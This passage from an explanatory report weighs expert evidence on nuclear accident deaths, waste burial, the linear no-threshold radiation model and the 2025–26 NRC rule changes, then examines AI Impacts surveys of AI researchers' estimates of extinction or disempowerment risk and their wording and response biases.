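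The nuclear figure is just as sensitive to one disaster. Ritchie counts 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, then divides the total by the roughly 97,000 TWh that the world's reactors produced between 1965 and 2021. The next table uses her figures for Fukushima and electricity and changes only the number of deaths from Chernobyl.

| Deaths from Chernobyl | Who is included | Nuclear deaths per TWh |
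|---|---|---|
| 31 | People who died in the accident or soon after | 0.02 |
| 433 | Ritchie's count | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | Predicted deaths among the 600,000 or so most exposed people | 0.07 |
| 9,000 | Predicted cancer deaths in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus | 0.12 |
| 33,000 | Predicted cancer deaths across the northern hemisphere | 0.36 |

The 4,000 figure comes from a 2005 report by the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected countries. The two highest estimates cover 70 years and come from researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, whom Pistner and Englert cite. Doctors could identify the 31 people who died at the time, but researchers calculate figures like 33,000 by estimating the small extra dose that each population received and multiplying it by an assumed cancer risk per unit of dose. Researchers disagree about whether that assumption holds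 at very low doses.

Even with 33,000 deaths, nuclear power would have killed about an eighth as many people per TWh as gas and less than a fiftieth as many as coal. Chernobyl would have to kill about 270,000 people for nuclear power to be as deadly as gas. In a 2009 book, Alexey Yablokov, a Russian biologist, and two co-authors estimated the toll at 985,000, a figure few radiation scientists accept. Yablokov and his co-authors attributed a general rise in deaths in the contaminated regions to radiation, but death rates were also rising in uncontaminated regions as the Soviet Union collapsed.

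The comparison with wind and solar power, which matters most for a list of climate-friendly investments, is much less certain. Ritchie's count makes nuclear power about as safe as both, but a count of 33,000 deaths would make it about nine times as deadly as wind and eighteen times as deadly as solar.

Small gaps between the three sources mean little, because the figures depend on which harms are counted. The Joint Research Centre cites a figure for normal nuclear operation equivalent to about 0.5 early deaths per TWh, many times Ritchie's 0.03. Ritchie counts only the two accidents, while the higher figure covers harm over the whole life cycle. Accident counts also understate the harm from wind and solar power, because making steel for turbines and silicon for solar panels causes pollution.

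### Deaths from Fukushima

Nearly all of the 2,314 deaths that Ritchie counts for Fukushima came from the evacuation and its aftermath, not from radiation. Many were elderly people whom the authorities rushed out of hospitals and care homes, or whose health declined after months in temporary housing. The total includes some people who fled the earthquake and tsunami rather than the nuclear accident. The Japanese government has accepted that radiation caused one worker's fatal lung cancer.

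The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which reviews radiation research for the UN General Assembly, has studied the accident repeatedly. According to the Joint Research Centre, the committee found no documented harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, and thought future effects were unlikely to be detectable. Doctors found many thyroid cancers when they screened the region's children, but the committee attributed this to sensitive ultrasound scans, which pick up small tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed.

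A "not discernible" increase in cancer could still mean a few hundred extra cases over several decades. These would not show up in the statistics, because about two million people lived in Fukushima prefecture and hundreds of thousands of them will get cancer for other reasons. Even that many extra cases would do much less harm than the evacuation did.

### Predicting rare accidents

Two disasters are a poor basis for predicting the next one, particularly because Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design without the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors. Engineers instead calculate the risk by listing the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and estimating how often each safety system would fail to respond. If a pipe bursts once in a thousand years and the emergency cooling fails one time in a hundred, the two happen together once in 100,000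 years. This method works only if the failures are independent and the list of causes is complete. If an earthquake could both break the pipe and cut the power to the emergency pumps, the estimate would be far too low.

The first full calculation of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a team that studied two American plants in detail. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The executive summary included a bolder claim, that a hundred reactors were about as likely as falling meteors to kill a thousand people in one accident.

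In January 1975 the physicist Hans Bethe and about thirty other prominent scientists, several of them Nobel laureates, declared that the United States had no reasonable alternative to using more nuclear power. That August the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, presented a declaration with more than 2,000 signatures calling for a drastic cut in reactor building until there were better answers on safety and waste. The number of signatures on each side was a poor guide to what most scientists thought. When the political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter surveyed American scientists a few years later, nearly nine in ten wanted nuclear development to continue, though many of them wanted it to go slowly.

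The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the Reactor Safety Study. In its 1978 report, the group praised the study's method and wanted regulators to use it more, but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error, and it called the executive summary a poor description of the contents. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

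The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, one core-melt accident would be expected in that time. The Joint Research Centre counts three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted. If the true rate were one in 20,000, there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents, so the record suggests, but does not prove, that the study's rate was too low. The study also covered only American designs. American reactors have had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of a core melt in that time would be about one in five.

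The study was more accurate about the consequences of such accidents. The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and the estimated radiation dose to the public implies about one death from cancer. Rasmussen's team had also warned that small leaks and human error deserved more attention than the huge pipe breaks that worried most engineers, and a small leak and human error both contributed to the accident.

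Fukushima was a worse failure of prediction. According to a paper that Pistner and Englert cite, the plant's owner had calculated a core-damage frequency as low as once in ten million years. That figure covered only faults arising inside the plant, for which it may have been accurate. The engineers had underestimated how high a tsunami could reach, and the wave flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once. SCHEER wants future calculations to include several reactors on one site failing together.

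The same problem affects the accident figures in the EU assessment. The Joint Research Centre took them from a Paul Scherrer Institute study. It gives about 0.0005 deaths per TWh for existing Western plants, or roughly one death a year from all the nuclear electricity in the world. For a new type of large reactor, the figure works out at about one death every 500 years. Pistner and Englert used a cruder method. They divided a figure of 10,000 deaths for Chernobyl by the 75,000 TWh that reactors produced from 1970 to 2008 and got about 0.13 deaths per TWh, more than 250 times the modelled figure for existing plants.

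Neither figure is a good guide to the risk of a modern reactor. The historical figure includes a Soviet design that nobody would build today. The modelled figure depends on engineers having anticipated every way a reactor could fail, and many had considered the Western-designed reactors at Fukushima safe. The Swiss researchers' uncertainty range spans a factor of about a hundred, but their best estimate is near the top, so the range barely allows for the risk being much higher than they think. Lewis's group criticised this kind of overconfidence.

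The Joint Research Centre estimates that the worst accident it considers at a new large reactor would kill about 30,000 people, nearly all through cancers that would appear years later. The estimate assumes a densely populated area and no evacuation. The Centre puts the accident's frequency at about once in ten billion reactor-years, which is too rare to check against experience. War or sabotage must be more likely than that in any real country, and Pistner and Englert complained that the assessment left both out. Six months after they published, Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe.

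They also found that the Joint Research Centre's summary was wrong to describe the worst cases for other technologies as historical. The Centre compared the 30,000 with roughly 10,000 deaths from a dam failure, but the dam figure for rich countries comes from a simulation of one Swiss dam in which people downstream get no warning. With about two hours' warning, the simulated deaths fall from as many as 11,000 to between 2 and 27. Banqiao shows that dams can kill on this scale, but the EU's rules for hydropower would keep dams that dangerous off the list. No wind turbine or solar panel could cause a disaster nearly as large.

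### Burying the waste

Most nuclear waste by volume is only slightly radioactive, and many countries already bury it near the surface, where it becomes harmless within about 300 years. Spent fuel is harder to dispose of because it can stay dangerous for 100,000 years or more. The usual plan is to seal it in metal canisters, surround them with clay and bury them several hundred metres down in stable rock, where no one would need to guard them. The Joint Research Centre reports a broad consensus among scientists and regulators that this is the safest workable option.

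In 2021 no country was yet disposing of high-level nuclear waste deep underground, though Finland, Sweden and France had the most advanced projects. The evidence for safety therefore comes from laboratory tests, computer models and natural analogues, such as uranium deposits where nuclear reactions started by themselves about two billion years ago. SCHEER judged that relying on models alone leaves moderate to high uncertainty, but it had no specialists in high-level waste and no time to consult any. BASE, which does have such specialists, objects to calling the problem technically solved, because any claim about the next million years has to be a projection.

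The nearest thing to a working example of underground disposal is a salt mine in New Mexico, where the United States has buried long-lived nuclear waste from its weapons programme since 1999. In 2014 a drum burst because workers had packed it with the wrong absorbent, a mistake that safety planners had not expected. The rock did not fail, but a small amount of radioactive material escaped and the site stopped taking waste for almost three years.

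Their positions are closer than they sound. BASE oversees Germany's search for a deep burial site, so it evidently doesn't consider burial hopeless. The two sides disagree about whether an untested but well-studied plan is good enough to justify making more waste.

### How far the experts agree

The Commission also asked the Article 31 Group of Experts, which advises it on radiation protection under the EU's nuclear treaty, to review the assessment. The group adopted its *Opinion of the Group of Experts referred to in Article 31* (2021) by 28 votes to one, with three abstentions. It accepted the accident death rates and agreed that deep burial is safe on present knowledge. It also thought the worst-case death toll was probably too high, because the usual model for small radiation doses is likely to overestimate cancer deaths.

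The 28 votes were far from independent, because the voters shared a profession and had discussed the report together. They also called the remaining risk "acceptable", which is partly a policy claim. Claudia Engelhardt, a German member, cast the only vote against. She stressed the uncertainties but accepted that burial is considered safe on present knowledge, and she agreed that European law protects people adequately. Her main objections were that each country should decide for itself what risk to accept, and that a death count leaves out most of a nuclear accident's effects.

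The second point is strong. About 335,000 people had to leave their homes after Chernobyl and 160,000 after Fukushima, according to research that Pistner and Englert cite. One estimate of the cost of Fukushima is $166 billion. Spread over all the nuclear electricity ever generated, that is less than 0.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour, but the losses were concentrated on the people who lost their towns. The Joint Research Centre called such effects important but left them out of its scope. The Article 31 Group of Experts defended this by saying that nobody had assessed them for other activities on the list either. Engelhardt replied that no other activity on the list needs safety systems like a reactor's, because none could do this kind of damage.

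BASE later called nuclear power's place on the list technically untenable, and Austria sued to have it removed. The EU's General Court rejected the case in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges held that the Commission had taken sufficient account of the risks from normal operation, severe accidents and high-level waste. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that Austria had failed to show a "manifest error of assessment". That test is easy for the Commission to pass, and the ruling that it acted within its powers does not settle the scientific dispute.

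None of the main parties is neutral. The Joint Research Centre began as the nuclear research centre of the European Communities. BASE wrote its response for the German environment ministry while Germany was closing its last reactors, and a foundation linked to the German Green party paid for Pistner and Englert's paper. The critics mostly don't dispute the figures for normal operation, which is some evidence that those figures are sound, given the critics' leanings. They mainly object to the treatment of accidents, mining, waste and weapons.

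There is near-consensus among experts that nuclear power in normal operation does far less harm than fossil fuels and about as little as renewables. Experts also agree that severe accidents are rare, but their estimates of the resulting deaths per TWh can differ by a factor of hundreds. Most specialists favour burying nuclear waste deep underground, but they disagree about how much confidence to place in a method with so little operating experience. Whether to build more reactors also depends on cost, the alternatives and how much weight to give a small chance of losing the use of a region for decades. Pew's finding that 65% of AAAS members favoured more plants concerns this broader question.

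## Whether small doses of radiation cause cancer

The highest estimates of Chernobyl's death toll are based on the assumption that doses too small to cause measurable harm still cause some cancers. The usual form of this assumption is the linear no-threshold model (LNT), in which cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and no dose is safe. Regulators have relied on this model for decades, but scientists still dispute whether it holds at small doses. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider it.

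### What the models predict

A common estimate is that a dose of one sievert raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about five percentage points. One millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert, and less than half of what the average person gets from natural sources in a year. Under the linear model, 1 mSv raises the chance of dying of cancer by one in 20,000. If a million people each receive that dose, the model predicts 50 deaths.

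A threshold model predicts no extra cancer deaths, because it assumes that radiation causes no cancer below some dose, such as 50 mSv. Supporters of hormesis, the idea that small doses are beneficial, would expect fewer cancer deaths than if nobody had received the dose. A supralinear model predicts more than 50 extra deaths, because it assumes that small doses do more harm per unit than large ones.

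Radiation causes cancer by damaging DNA. Halving a small dose roughly halves the number of cells hit but does not make each hit milder, which is the main biological argument that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. But cells repair most of the damage, and some badly damaged cells self-destruct. NRC staff argued in 2012 that there could be a threshold below which radiation adds no risk only if cells repaired damage perfectly at low doses or if a single track of radiation through a cell were harmless. Even imperfect repair could make small doses less harmful per unit than large ones, without making them safe.

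The evidence for hormesis is weak. *Low-dose radiation from A-bombs elongated lifespan and reduced cancer mortality* (2018) cites 290 men in Nagasaki who had unusually low death rates after receiving about 500 to 1,500 mSv. Those are large doses, and women showed no such benefit. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

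### Why the cancers are hard to count

About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, a category that excludes leukaemia and other blood cancers. Among the million people in the example, about 200,000 would die of solid cancer anyway. Chance would typically move that total by about 400 in either direction, so nobody could detect 50 extra deaths.

Larger studies help, but the number of people needed rises steeply as the dose falls. If the 5% figure is right, researchers would need about 100,000 people who had received 100 mSv, and as many who had received none, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 10 mSv they would need about ten million people in each group, and for 1 mSv about a billion.

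Even a huge study could give the wrong result if the groups differed in something besides radiation dose. Suppose smoking raises the chance of dying of cancer by ten percentage points. One extra smoker per 200 people in one group would then add as many cancer deaths as the linear model predicts from 10 mSv.

Cardarelli and Ulsh (2018), in *It Is Time to Move Beyond the Linear No-Threshold Theory*, argue against the model partly because nobody can detect harm from small doses received slowly. But most studies of such doses should find no harm even if the model is right, so their results are weak evidence against it. The difficulty of detecting harm also makes the model hard to refute, which is a fair criticism of a theory that guides expensive decisions.

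### Bomb survivors and nuclear workers

Most of what scientists know about radiation and cancer comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Radiation effects research foundation* (Gray and Feinberg, 2025) reports that the Life Span Study has about 120,000 participants, including people who were not exposed to the bombs. The survivors' added risk of dying of solid cancer is proportional to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, chance and small biases make any effect increasingly hard to detect. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* (2025) describes one analysis that found a significant increase in cancer below 100 mSv, and a later one in which the increase was not significant for men below 300 mSv.

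The atomic bomb survivors received their doses almost instantly, while nuclear workers receive theirs over a career. The survivors were also an unusual population, since frail people were more likely to die in the bombings and many healthy men were away at war.

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) avoids these problems by following people who wore radiation badges at work. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) followed 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States for an average of 35 years, during which 28,089 died of solid cancer. It compared workers of similar age, sex, social class and length of employment, and ignored doses from the last ten years because cancers take time to develop.

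They measured dose in grays, a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram of the body. For the gamma rays that made up most of the workers' exposure, one gray equals one sievert. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray. Few workers received close to a gray, and the average was about 18 milligrays (mGy), which implies a rise of about 1%. To look at small doses directly, the researchers repeated the analysis using only doses below various limits.

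| Cumulative doses included | Rise in solid cancer death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| Up to 200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| Up to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| Up to 50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| Up to 20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

The rise below 100 mGy was steeper than in the full data. That is hard to reconcile with a threshold at 100 mGy, because the rise below it should then have been close to zero. A threshold at 10 mGy would fit the results, because below 20 mGy the study can't distinguish harm from no effect or even a benefit.

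The researchers had no records of who smoked, so they checked indirectly whether smoking could explain the result. Leaving out lung cancer lowered the estimate only from 52% to 46%. Smoking also causes chronic lung disease, which low doses of radiation are not known to cause, and the researchers found little sign that this disease rose with dose. These checks make smoking an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, although they can't rule out a modest bias from it.

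Some of the results are puzzling. The rise was 122% per gray among workers hired from 1958 onwards but only 20% among those hired earlier. Poor early dose records may explain part of this. Among workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex, the rise per unit of dose was only a quarter to a third of the INWORKS figure, though their early records are uncertain too. The INWORKS estimate of 52% is also higher than the 32% per sievert found among male bomb survivors of working age, but the uncertainties overlap. A 52% rise on a 20% baseline is roughly ten percentage points per gray, twice the usual 5%. So the best recent evidence suggests that the usual figure is more likely too low than too high, at least for doses of tens of millisieverts.

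### Which model scientists accept

The main advisory bodies, including the UN's radiation committee and the International Commission on Radiological Protection, support the linear model for protecting people. Their support is partly a policy judgement, since a body can recommend a cautious assumption without believing it is exactly true. The American Nuclear Society, however, warns in *Risks of Exposure to Low-Level Ionizing Radiation* (2022) that the model may not adequately describe the harm from low doses.

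*Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* (2025) reports that a 2018 summary of key low-dose studies found strong support for the linear model in 17% of them, moderate support in 21%, weak to moderate support in 31% and no support in 17%, while 14% were inconclusive. We would expect this mixture if the linear model were roughly right, because a small study can easily miss the effect, but it would also fit a somewhat curved relationship between dose and risk.

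Surveys on this question are scarce. In *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) polled two groups that one might expect to disagree: scientists and engineers at four US national laboratories, and members of the Union of Concerned Scientists' campaign network. They analysed answers from about 870 people in each group, all with at least a master's degree. The threshold model was chosen as most likely to be correct by 70% of the laboratory staff and 48% of the network members.

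Both groups answered differently when asked which model should guide safety standards. More laboratory staff chose the linear model than any other, at 43%, while the campaign group's members favored the linear and supralinear models equally, at 36% each. In both groups, about half of those with an opinion wanted standards based on a more cautious model than the one they believed. A scientist's support for basing rules on the linear model is therefore poor evidence that they think it is true.

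The survey does not show that radiation specialists reject the linear model. Nearly half of the laboratory respondents were engineers, and probably few people in either group had studied cancer risk from low doses. The questionnaire also loosely described the threshold option as one in which effects are "minimal" below some dose, so people who expected small but real effects could have chosen it.

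### The American dispute over the rules

US rules cap the dose from licensed activities at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for members of the public. Below those caps, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. This principle follows from the linear model, because if every dose carries some risk, reducing even a small one has some benefit.

Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050. In it he claimed that the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) "lack sound scientific basis", and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider fixed limits instead. *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026) reports that some presenters at an NRC meeting in July 2025 called the linear model inappropriate for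 low doses, while others said recent science supports it. Craig Little of the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, said there were good data down to 100 mSv and almost none below. He did not think anyone had a good replacement for the linear model.

Later that month Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, published a report that called the science "unsettled". According to Nuclear News' *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025), the laboratory recommended dropping ALARA, raising the public limit to 5 mSv a year and considering a future limit of 100 mSv for workers. The report argued that studies had consistently failed to show significant harm from doses below 100 mSv received slowly. However, INWORKS, a large study, found a clear rise in cancer deaths among workers whose total career dose was below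 100 mSv. The Energy Department nevertheless cited the Idaho report when it removed ALARA from its own rules in January 2026.

In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* to keep the linear model, although Trump's order had seemed to invite a different course. The commission said that no "regulation-ready" alternative had enough support. It considered a fixed safe dose but found no scientific basis for one, and cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, far below the annual limit for workers.

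The NRC did propose to abolish ALARA, the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Employers would still give safety training to workers who expected more than 1 mSv a year and monitor individual doses above 5 mSv, but they would no longer have a general duty to push doses lower. For the public, operators could ignore projected doses below 0.25 mSv a year and weigh costs against benefits above that. The commission's example of a reasonable price is $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026, *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*). A person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, so at a 5% risk of death per sievert this comes to about $10 million per death prevented. That figure assumes that risk stays proportional to dose at low doses. Under a threshold model, the same spending would often prevent no deaths.

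Supporters of the looser rules say operators had forgotten the word "reasonably" and were spending money to remove trivial doses. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, makes this argument in Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (2026), but she also calls it "comical" to think that radiation rules are what stops new reactors. The NRC expects the changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, while a single plant can cost more than $30 billion.

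The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the NRC of accepting the science and then allowing higher doses to save companies money. The NRC replies that the dose limits for workers and the public stay the same. That is mostly true, but the proposal would allow exceptions and raise a separate constraint on radioactive emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) gives the NRC's own calculation that 70 years of exposure at the new level would cause about nine fatal cancers per 10,000 people, up from four at the old one.

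Much of this dispute is about what companies would do without the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), and how much it is worth doing to avoid a small risk. Better radiation biology would not settle either question. The American Nuclear Society, for instance, doubts the linear model but wanted regulators to apply ALARA as originally intended.

The comment period closed on 31 August 2026. A month earlier, the NRC expected to finish the rule "in the coming months" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). There was no sign of a final version by early December.

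### How evidence at higher doses limits the risk

Scientists can't measure the effect of 1 mSv, but they can estimate its possible range from what they know about larger doses. In the example of a million people, the threshold model predicts no deaths and the usual linear estimate is 50. The INWORKS result for doses up to 100 mGy would give about 220, and the top of its confidence interval about 360. These estimates differ widely in relative terms, but even at the highest, each person's chance of dying of cancer would rise only from 20% to about 20.04%.

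These figures assume that cancer risk rises in a straight line between zero and 100 mGy. If it rose much more steeply at the lowest doses, 1 mSv could in principle be much more harmful than they suggest. But natural radiation varies by more than 1 mSv from place to place, and according to the Idaho paper, researchers have not observed harm in populations with much higher natural levels. The data can't exclude a few extra cancers in those populations, but a very steep rise should have been visible. Nobody has comparable data on smaller AI disasters with which to limit estimates of extinction risk.

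The choice of model matters most when millions of people each receive a small dose, as after Chernobyl. It matters less for a worker who receives the maximum 50 mSv every year, because 40 years at that limit add up to 2,000 mSv, well within the range where the harm is clear. Richardson estimates that a career at the limit would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. Real doses are usually far lower. In 2023, 22% of the Energy Department's monitored staff received a measurable dose, and those who did averaged 0.5 mSv.

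Regulators can therefore make some decisions without knowing which model is right. Shielding that costs $100,000 per person-rem avoided fails the NRC's test under both the linear model and a threshold model. It would fail even at the top of the INWORKS range, where the reasonable price would be about $37,000. The decision is harder if the shielding costs $1,000 per person-rem, which is well worth paying under the linear model but could be a waste of money under a threshold model. A regulator who buys it spends a modest amount to protect people in case the linear model is right.

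## Surveys of AI researchers on extinction

Most of the evidence on what experts think about extinction comes from asking AI researchers for a probability, since there are no past AI catastrophes to study. AI Impacts, a project that Katja Grace leads, did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest survey drew 1,580 researchers. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The extinction figures that people usually quote come from the larger 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

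### How AI Impacts put the question

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which about 18,500 worked. In October 2023 they invited each person to take a survey, offering $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Fifteen per cent responded.

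Every participant got two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they had to assume that someone will eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided a probability of 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

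The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three wordings of the second question. About half estimated the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. A quarter got the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The remaining quarter estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome.

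| Question, shortened | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean | Mean in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | Not asked |
| Chance that inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 20.5% |
| Chance that the long-run effect is extremely bad, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 14% |

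Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of participants gave at least a 10% chance. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

AI researchers' estimates vary widely. For the first question in the table, Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range of 19 percentage points. The median is 5%, so the bottom of that range must lie between 0% and 5%, and the top between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of AI researchers therefore put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at roughly one in five or higher, and another quarter put it at one in twenty or lower, perhaps much lower. On the question about losing control, the range is 29 points wide, so its top must be at least 29%.

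Many participants were uncertain whether the outcome would be good or bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, more than half gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

### How much the wording matters

Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But the median answer was 10% to the question about control and 5% to the general question. The researchers asked about control were a random subset, and a gap that large between the means would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Perhaps the words "inability to control" bring to mind a particular story, which is easier to believe than an abstract possibility.

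The question about long-run effects has the opposite problem, because its mean answer, 9%, is lower than one would expect. "Extremely bad" should cover at least as much as extinction or disempowerment, and the question also assumes that the dangerous machines exist. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so they may have given this one less to leave enough for the other four. Differences like these suggest that the averages could easily be off by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to AI.

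Some critics see a much bigger problem in the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". On this view, asking people for the probability of extinction suggests to them that it is a serious possibility.

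Katja Grace answers this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She says half the participants answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since everyone eventually had to give a number for the chance of extinction.

In an experiment on college graduates, some participants first read about other unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then estimated existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of participants who answered in the ordinary way. A millionfold reduction would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

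Grace doubts that AI researchers made the same mistake. She argues that someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to type a whole number would probably type 0 or 1, not 5. Many participants also gave answers such as 10% or 50%, which can't all be attempts to express a tiny number. These are good points. She adds that researchers who have thought more about the subject give somewhat higher numbers, whereas they should give lower ones if encountering other rare risks made people's estimates more realistic. This is less convincing, because people who were already worried probably think about the subject more. AI Impacts knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, so the experiment would be worth repeating on people who work with probabilities professionally.

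The questions also don't specify how AI would cause the disaster or how much power humanity would have to lose. One researcher might count a permanent AI-assisted dictatorship, while another counts only the death of everyone. Grace concedes this ambiguity. Some participants commented on dangers other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. A headline that reports a "5% chance of extinction" is therefore inaccurate, because the answers cover extinction and disempowerment together, and the share for literal extinction could be small.

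### Whether worried researchers were likelier to answer

Over 15,000 people received the invitation and did not reply. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend fifteen minutes on a survey than those who consider the subject silly. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as their colleagues, and made up 40% of the replies, they would be only about 18% of the people invited. Even after that large correction, almost one in five AI researchers would give at least a 10% chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction.

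Grace thinks a bias that large is implausible. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so very few quit when they saw the word "extinction". Only 10.3% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. If all of these people gave higher answers than everyone else, removing them would shift the median to the answer previously at about the 45th percentile, which according to AI Impacts was also 5%.

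About 15% of the people who looked at the questions then left the survey, as Dietterich did. If all of them would have answered zero, the share of researchers giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall to just under 5%. The views of people who never opened the survey are a larger unknown. In 2024 Grace invited them to explain why they hadn't, but only twelve did. Two of the twelve said, among other reasons, that they expected this kind of research to have bad consequences, such as support for slowing AI down.

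Women responded to the survey about two-thirds as often as average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, with a median of 10%. Respondents in a perfectly balanced sample might therefore be slightly more worried overall.

The best evidence against self-selection comes from participants who had given the subject little or no thought and had discussed it "a few times" at most. They had no cause to promote, and their median estimate was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

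But if researchers who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% estimate is closer to an educated first impression than to the result of expert study. A toxicologist on the National Academies' GM committee spent months reading feeding trials before reaching a conclusion. Most of the AI Impacts participants knew a great deal about training AI systems, but many had never tried to work out whether those systems could end civilisation.

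Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder. She adds that much of the money went to paying participants to reduce bias. It is hard to see how a funder could influence the answers of 2,778 respondents, but it could have more influence on the choice of questions, which Dietterich complained about.

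### Whether AI researchers can forecast

The effects of AI depend both on how it works and on what companies, governments and armies do with it. AI researchers have no special training in predicting the latter. Grace and colleagues say that their participants are not skilled forecasters. They also point out that when the answers to a question differ this much, most must be far from the truth.

The forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive give more reason for doubt. The participants collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Answers also differed by question format. People who named the year by which the chance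 would reach 50% put high-level machine intelligence about 17 years away, while those who gave the chance for particular years put it 34 years away.

These dates also moved quickly. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and about fourteen months later the date was 2047. The extinction figures hardly changed. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% among the 352 participants in 2016. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the same figure for the 738 participants in 2022, and notes that another team got 2% from a similar question. In 2023 the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the means for extinction or disempowerment barely moved.

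The estimated risk stayed at 5% even though researchers expected the machines to arrive thirteen years sooner, which would leave less time to make them safe. Perhaps researchers had already settled their views on the danger. Or they may write "5%" to mean that something is unlikely but they wouldn't rule it out, in which case almost no news would change their answer.

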